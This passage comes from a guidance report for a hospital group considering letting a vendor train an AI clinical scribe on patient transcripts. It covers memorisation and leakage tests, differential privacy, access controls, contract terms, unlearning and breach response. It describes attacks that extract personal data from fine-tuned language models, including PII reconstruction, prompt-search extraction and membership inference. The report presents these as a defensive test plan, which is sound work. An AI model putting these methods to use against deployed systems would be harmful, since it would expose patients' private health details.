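To check whether the model was inferring a diagnosis or had memorised it, the researchers changed the patient's age and ran the model again. If a small change makes a sensitive diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorised that patient. In the two cases they show in detail, hepatitis C and alcohol abuse, the predictions stayed similar for patients of similar ages, which suggests that the model had learned a general pattern. This check would suit transcripts well. A tester could ask the vendor's model about a school principal whose twins were in a bus crash, then change the crash to a train accident. If the model's answer included the drinking problem only for the bus crash, the model would probably have memorised Mrs Tasker's transcript.

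*Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (Furukawa and Oprea, 2026) describes the test closest to the hospital group's project. Furukawa and Oprea added invented email addresses, cities and birth dates to medical conversations, fine-tuned models on them, and then tried to recover these details for a named person. Knowing even a little about the person's situation, such as a summary of their symptoms, could make the attack substantially more successful.

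Furukawa and Oprea's strongest attacker had the whole conversation with only the personal details removed. They consider this attacker important because a vendor might train a model on the original transcripts and share only de-identified copies. Anyone with a copy could then use the model to try to recover the missing details. The vendor should therefore de-identify the transcripts before training. It can also make the attack harder by hiding token probabilities from users, since Furukawa and Oprea needed them.

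A weak test can miss leaks. Zhu and Tran (2025), in *GEP*, trained a small medical chatbot on patients' questions from HealthCareMagic, after adding 1,000 invented pairs of names and conditions. Simple questions recovered very few of the pairs, but an automated search for better prompts recovered up to 60 times as many. A vendor that reports no leaks should also report how thoroughly it tested for them.

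### Removing repeated text

Removing duplicates is the easiest remedy, and the vendor should do it anyway. Software can find passages that recur in a patient's notes and keep only one copy. It should also look for near-duplicates, because doctors often change a date or a dose after copying. The vendor can also limit how many visits it uses from each patient and stop training as soon as the model stops improving on other patients' conversations.

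This reduces memorisation but can't rule it out, because a model may store an unusual sentence it has seen only a few times. Searching for repeated wording would also miss a story Mrs Tasker told differently at each visit.

### Training with differential privacy

Developers can also train the model with differential privacy, which limits how much any one record, even an unusual conversation, can affect it. The software calculates how each training example would change the model's weights, scales down any change above a fixed size, then adds random noise to the combined changes. As with the word-level methods, a smaller ε gives stronger protection.

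Differentially private training works well against the copying of long or distinctive passages. Sarkar, Sarmin and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of differentially private fine-tuning of large language models*, describe an experiment in which researchers planted phrases containing private information in business reviews. A model trained the ordinary way repeated four of the five phrases. A model trained with ε set to 4 repeated none, even when a phrase had appeared 100 times. They also report that VaultGemma, a Google model trained with differential privacy, showed no detectable memorisation when testers gave it the first 50 tokens of a training passage and looked for the next 50.

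Their own results were less reassuring. They fine-tuned three models on 1,304 clinical notes in which realistic substitutes had already replaced the patients' real identifiers. They then removed any identifiers from a set of key phrases, had each model write synthetic notes from those phrases, and counted how many of the original notes had an identifier reappear in the matching synthetic note.

| Model | No differential privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 1 |
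|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) | 29 | 30 | 27 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 25 | 19 | 13 |
| GPT-2 Large | 49 | 28 | 15 |

The strictest setting helped GPT-2 considerably but made almost no difference to Llama 3.1 in this version of the test. With longer prompts, the number for Llama 3.1 fell from 39 to 25. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that differential privacy alone does not make synthetic notes meet HIPAA's de-identification standards.

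#### Why the guarantee can still hold

Differential privacy compares a model trained with a particular record to one trained without it. It doesn't guarantee that words from the record will never appear in an output. In one of the researchers' examples, a patient worked at Alaska Air. The prompt kept the phrase "continues to work at Alaska", and the model wrote that he had been walking home from "Alaska Airlines". The synthetic note named his employer without breaking the guarantee, because a model trained without his record could easily have written the same thing. The airline is well known, and the prompt contained half its name.

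Sarkar and colleagues think most of the remaining leaks came from words the models already knew before fine-tuning. Giving the same prompts to a model that had never seen the notes would help show how many matches were coincidences. Whether a match is a coincidence may not matter much to the patient, because a reader who recognises the right employer next to the right diagnosis learns the same thing either way.

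The guarantee may also cover less than a patient would expect. If it applies to each note separately, a patient with several notes gets weaker protection. Patients in the family practice data had 14 notes each on average. In the simplest form of differential privacy, an ε of 1 for each note becomes an ε of up to 14 for all of a patient's notes together:

e¹ ≈ 2.7, but e¹⁴ ≈ 1,200,000

The first number limits how much one note can raise the probability of any result. The second is so large that it guarantees almost nothing. The vendor should therefore calculate ε for each patient across all their visits.

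Noise can also make the model less useful. GPT-2's synthetic notes covered 24% of the requested topics without differential privacy, but only 5% at ε = 1. The Llama models did not lose coverage this way. Nobody asked clinicians whether any of the notes were good enough to use, so the vendor would have to measure how differential privacy affects its scribe's mistakes.

### Filtering what the model writes

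An output filter runs a de-identification tool on the model's text before the user sees it. This can catch a memorised phone number or surname. But a scribe needs to write the current patient's name and diagnosis, so the filter would have to compare the draft with the conversation and remove only the identifying details that nobody mentioned.

Filters also miss some sensitive information. After fine-tuning on identifiable records, the model that Li and colleagues tested reproduced 3,192 identifiers when given the openings of the 10,000 records. Most were dates or ages, but 901 were names. The researchers read 200 of the outputs themselves and found 30 identifiers that the detection tool had missed, as well as 98 other sensitive details, including substance use and family relationships, that no list of identifiers covers.

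If the vendor publishes the model's weights, anyone can run the model without the filter. The group should treat filters as an extra safeguard and judge the model by its unfiltered output.

### Releasing synthetic dialogues instead

The vendor might instead use a private model to write invented consultations, then train its commercial scribe only on those. This helps because outsiders cannot query the private model and the scribe is not trained on the original transcripts. But the invented consultations can still reveal patient information, as the identifiers in the synthetic notes show.

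The prompts can be a bigger privacy risk than the model. When Sarkar and colleagues left identifiers in the key phrases, the number of affected notes for Llama 3.1 at ε = 1 rose from 27 to 293. A vendor should therefore start from invented patients rather than summaries of real ones. It should also search the finished dialogues for identifiers and long passages from the original transcripts, and discard any dialogue that contains them.

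### A minimum test plan for the vendor

The vendor has to prepare for the tests before it trains the model, because it will need patients for comparison whom the model has never seen. It should:

1. Choose 2,000 patients at random and keep all their visits out of training.
2. Add 100 invented patients to the training data, each with an invented name and an unusual story. Some should appear once and others five or 20 times, to show how repetition affects memorisation.
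3. Agree with the group on the results that would stop a release, and write them down.

After training, someone outside the model team should test the exact version the vendor plans to release, with any filters switched off. The tester should use 2,000 patients from the training data and the 2,000 kept out of it. The prompts should reflect what a neighbour, a billing clerk and someone with the de-identified transcript would each know. Like the re-identification tests, this test must run on a system that the group's contracts cover.

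| Test | What to compare | Result that should stop the release |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim extraction | Runs of 30 tokens in the output and in the patient's transcripts, ignoring standard phrases | Any passage that is specific to one patient and reveals something private |
| Names and contact details | Outputs and the group's patient list, with people reading a sample | Any identifier that the model links to the right patient and that was not in the prompt |
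| Diagnosis in other words | Patients in the training data and similar patients outside it, for HIV, abortion, addiction and mental illness | Clearly better results for patients in the training data |
| Changed details | The same prompt with a different age or life event | A correct sensitive diagnosis that disappears after a medically irrelevant change |
| Membership inference | Transcripts in the training data and transcripts outside it | More than 2% of training transcripts flagged when the attack wrongly flags 1% of the others, or any clear signal for mental health visits |
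| Invented patients | Private details that the prompt leaves out | Any correct detail about an invented patient who appeared no more often than real patients do |

These limits are judgements, and the group could reasonably choose stricter ones. If the tester finds no leaks among 2,000 patients in the training data, the true rate could still be about 0.15% by the rule of thumb used for missed names, or 150 people in a corpus of 100,000 patients. The tester should therefore add patients with unusual stories, because the model is more likely to memorise them. In Europe, the vendor could also use the results to support a claim that the model is anonymous.

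A scribe also needs to be tested for putting other people's personal information into a patient's note, as the Toronto scribe did with the wife's leg pain. *Evaluating privacy leakages in LLM-driven ambient clinical documentation* (Chim, Pearson and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem. The tester can act out visits in which relatives talk about their own health, then check the draft notes. Such mistakes don't show that the model has memorised its training data, but the vendor should correct them before hospitals use the product.

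If the model fails a memorisation test, the vendor can retrain from the original base model after removing the repeated or unusual passages, or retrain for fewer epochs or with differential privacy. Further training of the failed version may not be enough. Li and colleagues found that a model that had memorised passages from medical guidelines could still reproduce most of them after fine-tuning on a different task. Adding a filter to the failed version should not count as a pass. The retrained model should go through every test again, with newly chosen patients from the training data and prompts the model team has not seen.

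## Controlling access and handling withdrawal and misuse

The form of access the hospital group gives the vendor for training a model affects what the group can do later if a patient withdraws or an engineer breaks the rules. The group can delete the transcripts itself if the vendor works on the group's computers, but it has to trust the vendor to delete them if the vendor holds its own copy.

### Four ways to give access

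Open release lets anyone download the data. Other researchers can easily check results, but the custodian can't recall copies or find out who has them. Clayton and colleagues describe a project that releases its data openly, but those data come from cell lines that scientists collected decades ago. A hospital should not release real consultations openly, because anyone could use a web-searching agent to try to identify the patients.

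With credentialed download, the custodian checks applicants and has them sign terms before they receive a copy. Downloads from AI-READI, an American diabetes dataset, also carry a watermark, a hidden mark that can help show whose copy leaked. The hospital group could do something similar by adding a different small set of invented patients to each recipient's copy.

In a secure environment, developers work on the custodian's system and can't take the data away. CHoRUS works this way, and the European Health Data Space will too. The main drawback is cost. Clayton and colleagues note that repeatedly refining a model on rented cloud computers can become extremely expensive, while a hospital that uses its own computers has to provide the hardware and staff, and may fall behind on security.

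In federated training, the model travels instead of the data:

1. The vendor sends a copy of its model to each clinic.
2. Each clinic trains its copy on its own transcripts.
3. The clinics send back the changes to the model's weights.
4. The vendor combines the changes and starts another round.

The group's Dublin, London and Sydney transcripts could then stay in their own countries. But Clayton and colleagues warn that accuracy can fall when the data differ between sites, as they would if one clinic mostly treated sports injuries and another mostly treated older patients.

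| Access | What it prevents | What can still go wrong | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open release | Nothing after download | Anyone can try to identify patients | Low for the custodian, high for patients |
| Credentialed download | Anonymous use | A user can copy the data or pass them on | Staff to check applicants |
| Secure environment | Bulk copying, if the controls work | Users can still read transcripts, and a model may carry text out | Computing, and staff to check what leaves |
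| Federated training | The vendor receiving the transcripts | The model can still memorise them | Computers and engineers at every site |

A secure environment suits the vendor's request best. The group would run the leakage tests before the model leaves the environment, and the vendor could pay for the computing. Before that, the group has to deal with any original recordings still on the vendor's servers.

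### How MIMIC controls access

MIMIC is a series of hospital datasets from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. Researchers obtain it through PhysioNet, a website run by a laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). MIMIC contains notes and other records rather than conversations, but its rules are public and many researchers have worked under them. The current version, MIMIC-IV, covers patients who came to the emergency department or intensive care between 2008 and 2019. *MIMIC-IV-Note* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2023) describes its text collection of 331,794 discharge summaries and more than 2.3 million radiology reports. The hospital's review board waived the requirement for patients' consent.

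Johnson, Bulgarelli and colleagues (2023), in *MIMIC-IV, a freely accessible electronic health record dataset*, explain how the team prepared the records:

1. They left out children and anyone on a list of people who needed extra protection.
2. They gave each patient and each hospital stay a random number.
3. They shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. In the previous version, according to *MIMIC-III, a freely accessible critical care database*, this put hospital stays between 2100 and 2200, and patients over 89 appeared to be more than 300 years old.
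4. They ran two tools on the text, one based on rules and one a neural network, and replaced anything that either flagged with three underscores.
5. People then reviewed the results.

The tools' recall was 99.9% on radiology reports, and a manual review of discharge summaries found no remaining identifiers. Even so, if each radiology report originally contained five identifiers (an assumption for illustration), the tools would have missed about 11,600:

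2,321,355 × 5 × 0.001 ≈ 11,600

Most of the missed identifiers would probably be dates or staff names. But a missed name is easy to spot among the underscores that replace removed identifiers, so MIMIC also depends on controlling who reads it.

PhysioNet's staff check the information that applicants submit about themselves and their research. Applicants also take a course on research with human subjects and sign a data use agreement. Students have to name their supervisor as a reference, according to MIMIC's website. Approval normally takes one to two weeks, according to PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?*, but in June PhysioNet warned of significant delays after staffing changes, in its *2026 News* (2026). Each user needs individual approval and can't share the data with a team or class. PhysioNet also blocks users in China, Russia and other listed countries from certain datasets to comply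 with the Justice Department's rule on foreign transfers, as *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) explains.

PhysioNet's short licence requires users to keep the data secure, not share access, and not try to identify any person or institution. They may use the data only for scientific research, and must report any detail that might identify someone. These duties continue after the agreement ends. The licence does not limit how long users may keep the data, provide a right of inspection, or require users to delete copies. That may be adequate for academics, who risk their careers by breaking the rules, but the hospital group should ask more of a company.

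On PhysioNet, approved users can get measurements computed from the recordings in Bridge2AI-Voice, a dataset that links voices to health conditions. To get the raw audio, they must submit a separate application and have their institution sign off.

#### Sending MIMIC records to a commercial language model

A researcher who pastes a clinical note into a chatbot shares that note with another company. PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) says the data use agreement prohibits sharing the data with third parties, including through APIs (connections that let one program send data to another). It strongly recommends models that run locally. If researchers use a cloud service anyway, it requires that the service not retain the data, and says they should verify that nobody at the company will read the data and that the company won't train on them. Researchers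 who can't verify how a service handles data shouldn't use it.

The rule is awkward because it starts with a ban and then explains how to use the services. It also leaves researchers to check the services themselves. PhysioNet's *Responsible use of MIMIC data with online services like GPT* (2023) had suggested particular services, including Microsoft's Azure OpenAI with human review switched off, but the 2025 notice endorses none. Under the earlier guidance, *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* also sent data to the AI company Cohere, after the research team decided for itself that the company's practices were safe.

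*UIC-AIHealth4All at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (2026) describes a more careful arrangement. The University of Illinois Chicago team used Azure under a HIPAA contract, but they also had to apply to Microsoft to stop its staff from reviewing their prompts and the model's answers. This suggests that a HIPAA contract alone doesn't prevent such reviews, so the hospital group should ask to see the vendor's settings as well as its contracts.

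#### Sharing models trained on MIMIC

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) says that any dataset or model derived from MIMIC should be treated as sensitive and, if shared, should be shared on PhysioNet under the same agreement as the original data. This is consistent with evidence that Me-LLaMA could repeat passages from MIMIC notes. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (2026) does not release its MIMIC-trained models because of this risk.

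The guideline also covers material that looks invented. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (Du, Yu and colleagues, 2026) turned MIMIC-IV records into 324 simulated encounters, in which the patient's answers come from a real person's hospital records. A model's answers can be sensitive too. *Dissociating Answerability from Extraction in LLM Question Answering over Radiology Reports* (2026) tested 13 language models on MIMIC reports and published its code and prompts, but withheld any answers that quoted a report.

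If the hospital group adopted this rule, every customer would need approval to use the model, so the vendor could not sell its scribe. The group would have to exempt a model that had passed the leakage tests, but it could still apply the rule to earlier versions and to any dialogues the vendor generates from the transcripts.

### What the contract should cover

Brian Jackson, Bonnie Kaplan and colleagues interviewed and surveyed 24 informatics leaders at American healthcare organisations for a study published in 2024. Kusterbeck reports that most of the organisations had no specific policies for sharing clinical data externally, even with companies, and relied on HIPAA's de-identification standards. Some leaders who were responsible for the sharing did not know whether a policy existed. Many said their hospitals had no well-developed technical way to let patients opt out.

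Twenty-four people are too few to establish a national rate, but they were well placed to know about their own organisations. Jackson also noticed that ethics boards examine academic research far more closely than sales of de-identified data, although one organisation's board reviewed every external request. The AMA recommends that contracts require independent ethics review and verifiable audits.

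| Term | What the hospital group should require |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Training and testing one named scribe. A new product needs new approval. |
| Re-identification | No attempt to identify or contact anyone, by hand or with software, and a duty to report accidental recognition. |
| Onward transfer | No access for subcontractors, outside AI services or a company that buys the vendor, unless the group agrees in writing. |
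| Retention | A deletion date that covers backups, logs and original audio, with a signed certificate afterwards. |
| Audit | Monthly access logs, and inspections by someone the vendor does not choose. |
| Ownership of the model | Who owns the weights, who may license them, and when the vendor must stop using them. |

The retention term needs a date for each kind of file. If it limits only recordings, for example to the month alleged in the Sharp lawsuit, the group won't know how long transcripts can be kept.

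Ownership is the contract term most likely to cause an argument. The vendor will want to own the model because it pays for the engineers and supplies the base model. The group can concede this if it keeps the right to make the vendor withdraw the model after a serious breach. Without that right, the group could get its transcripts back while the vendor kept selling a model trained on them.

### What a patient can still withdraw

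Suppose Mrs Tasker tells the group that she no longer wants her conversation used. What the group can do depends on when she asks.

| When she withdraws | What the group can do | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Before de-identification | Leave her transcript out | Her medical record, which the group keeps for her care |
| After de-identification | Find her transcript by its code and delete it everywhere the group can reach | Copies that others have downloaded, and backups until someone overwrites them |
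| After training | Delete the transcript and leave it out of the next model | Whatever the current model has learned from it |

The group needs its private list of codes to find her transcript after de-identification. If it has destroyed the list but kept the originals, it could search the cleaned files for a distinctive sentence from her original. If it has destroyed both, it may be unable to find an ordinary visit. Keeping the list creates a conflict for the Dublin clinic, because its transcripts then remain subject to the GDPR. If a project promises patients they can withdraw, the clinic should keep the list until the withdrawal deadline has passed.

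#### The right to erasure

The GDPR lets people demand that an organisation erase their personal data in certain circumstances, such as when they withdraw the consent a project relied on and no other legal ground applies. The organisation normally has a month to respond. If it erases the data, it must also tell anyone who received them, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort.

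The right has several limits:

- It doesn't apply to anonymous data.
- An organisation that can show it can't identify the person generally doesn't have to comply, unless the person supplies information that makes identification possible.
- Researchers can refuse if erasure would make their research impossible or seriously impair it. Removing one transcript from 100,000 would rarely do so.
- Withdrawing consent doesn't make earlier training unlawful.

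A request can extend to the model if the model still contains personal data, which the EDPB accepts is possible. The GDPR doesn't specify how a developer should remove one person's data from the model's weights.

#### Can a model forget a patient?

Machine unlearning is meant to make a model behave as if it had never been trained on certain data. The reliable method is to retrain the model without those data. This is prohibitively expensive for a large base model, but the vendor's scribe is a base model fine-tuned on a much smaller set of transcripts. The vendor can start again from the base model and repeat only the fine-tuning, leaving those data out.

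In 2021, Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a way to reduce the retraining needed when data is withdrawn. The developer splits the data into groups, trains a separate model on each group and combines the models' answers. If a patient withdraws, the developer retrains only the model that used that patient's data. However, each model learns from less data, and combining several drafts of a clinical note is harder than combining votes on a diagnosis.

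Other, faster methods adjust the finished model so that it is less likely to produce the unwanted text. In 2024, Shi and colleagues tested eight of these methods in a benchmark called MUSE, using news articles and Harry Potter books. Most reduced the model's ability to repeat the text, but only one avoided serious privacy leakage. The methods often made the model worse in general, and they worked poorly when removal requests came one after another, as patients' requests would.

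The same year, Zhang and colleagues found that compressing a model can bring back knowledge it was meant to have forgotten. Developers often compress models by storing their weights less precisely, which saves memory. On average, the unlearned models in their test had kept 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, but 83% was recoverable after compression. These tests are two years old and did not use medical conversations, so newer methods may do better. In 2026, a vendor that offers unlearning should still have to show that the model passes the leakage tests for the withdrawn patients, including after compression.

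A better promise is to retrain on a schedule. If 2% of the group's 100,000 patients withdrew over a year, that would be 2,000 people, or five or six a day. The vendor could not retrain for each one, but it could retrain every three months without the data of the 500 or so patients who had withdrawn since the last version. It would also have to retire the old version at every hospital that used it and discard any synthetic dialogues based on the withdrawn transcripts.

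### When a regulator makes a company delete its model

The FTC has sometimes required companies to delete models as well as the data behind them. The law firm Mintz (2024) traces this remedy to a 2019 case against Cambridge Analytica, which had collected Facebook users' data illegally. In 2021, the photo app company Everalbum had to delete, within 90 days, any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with improperly collected data. Under that wording, a scribe vendor could not save its model by mixing a hospital's improperly collected transcripts with legitimate data. According to *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*, a legal study of the remedy, other regulators and people who sue companies have begun to ask for it too.

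A company can lose a model because another company broke a promise to its users. In 2014 the dating site OkCupid gave users' photos to Clarifai, an AI company, in breach of its own privacy policy. OkCupid settled with the FTC in March 2026. Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026) reports that Clarifai said the following month it had deleted 3 million photos and the facial recognition models trained on them. The FTC had not accused Clarifai of wrongdoing, and the settlement included no financial penalty, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*. The deletion came 12 years after the transfer, when Clarifai had probably already got most of the use it wanted from the models.

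The FTC may also order deletion less often. Law360's *US FTC could be headed away from data deletion remedies* reports that, on the day of the OkCupid settlement, FTC commissioner Mark Meador said people view deleting data and algorithms as among "the more extreme measures", though he kept every option open. The hospital group should therefore write the power to have a model deleted into the contract rather than count on the FTC.

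### Patient data in AI tools at Weill Cornell

Patient data can be misused without an outside attack. *Patient info improperly used in radiology AI research, academic institution says* (Stempniak, 2026) describes a case at Weill Cornell Medicine in New York. The institution learned on 6 September 2026 that people had entered patient information into AI tools for radiology research without the patients' permission, breaking its privacy policies. The information included medical record numbers, examination dates, doctors' names and diagnoses, but not patients' names or addresses. Weill Cornell suspended the research, asked for the data to be deleted, gave staff more training and published a notice on 5 November. It said it had found no evidence that unauthorised people had accessed the information.

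The data had no names but was still not de-identified, because medical record numbers are on HIPAA's list of identifiers. An outsider could do little with the number, but anyone with access to the hospital's system could look it up.

Loma Linda University Health in California had a similar incident in May 2026. Someone working on a study mistakenly uploaded a file with a record number, a birth date and some orthopaedic details to an outside AI platform. Loma Linda University Health (2026) says an ethics board had approved the study. Approval evidently doesn't prevent a mistake months later, so the hospital group also needs to block unapproved AI services on the computers that hold the transcripts and review the logs for uploads. Staff should be able to report their own mistakes without fearing for their jobs, because an early report may be the only sign that something went wrong.

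HIPAA requires hospitals to notify patients of a breach without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering it. Investigations take time, but patients can't protect themselves until they know about the breach. Weill Cornell published its notice on the 60th day. Loma Linda may have done the same, if 260528, the first digits of its reference number, is the date of discovery.

### What to do after a suspected incident

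The AMA advises organisations to plan for a breach before one happens. Suppose an engineer at the vendor admits to pasting 600 transcripts, some of them from Dublin, into a public chatbot, and a stranger then emails the group claiming to know who Mrs Tasker is. The group should:

1. Record when it learned of the incident, because legal deadlines run from then. Under the GDPR, the Dublin clinic has 72 hours to notify the regulator unless a risk to patients is unlikely.
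2. Suspend the engineer's access and the project, but preserve the logs and the uploaded files as evidence.
3. Avoid telling the stranger whether the guess is right, since confirming it would complete the re-identification. One or two of the group's own staff can check it privately.
4. Ask the chatbot company to delete the transcripts, and to state in writing whether anyone read them, whether backups remain and whether it used them for training.
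5. Establish whether the files were properly de-identified. If they contained PHI, HIPAA presumes a breach unless a documented assessment finds a low probability that someone compromised the information. The assessment considers what the files contained, who received them, whether anyone actually viewed them and how far the group has reduced the risk.
6. Notify the people and authorities that each law requires. For a HIPAA breach that affects 500 or more people, the group must tell HHS within the same 60 days as the patients, and it must tell the media if more than 500 live in one state. State laws and contracts may set shorter deadlines. If the vendor's consumer app were involved, the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule could apply. That rule remains in force, although the FTC withdrew an older policy statement about it in September 2026, as ASHE's *FTC rescinds policy statement extending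 breach notification rule to apps* explains.
7. Tell Mrs Tasker what the transcript revealed and what the group can't undo. Her brother's drinking is in it too, but contacting him would reveal that she had seen a doctor, so the group should speak to her first.
8. Have the expert reassess the risk for the remaining transcripts, and test any model that the incident may have affected. Access should resume only after the group has corrected the cause, and the group may decide to end the contract instead.
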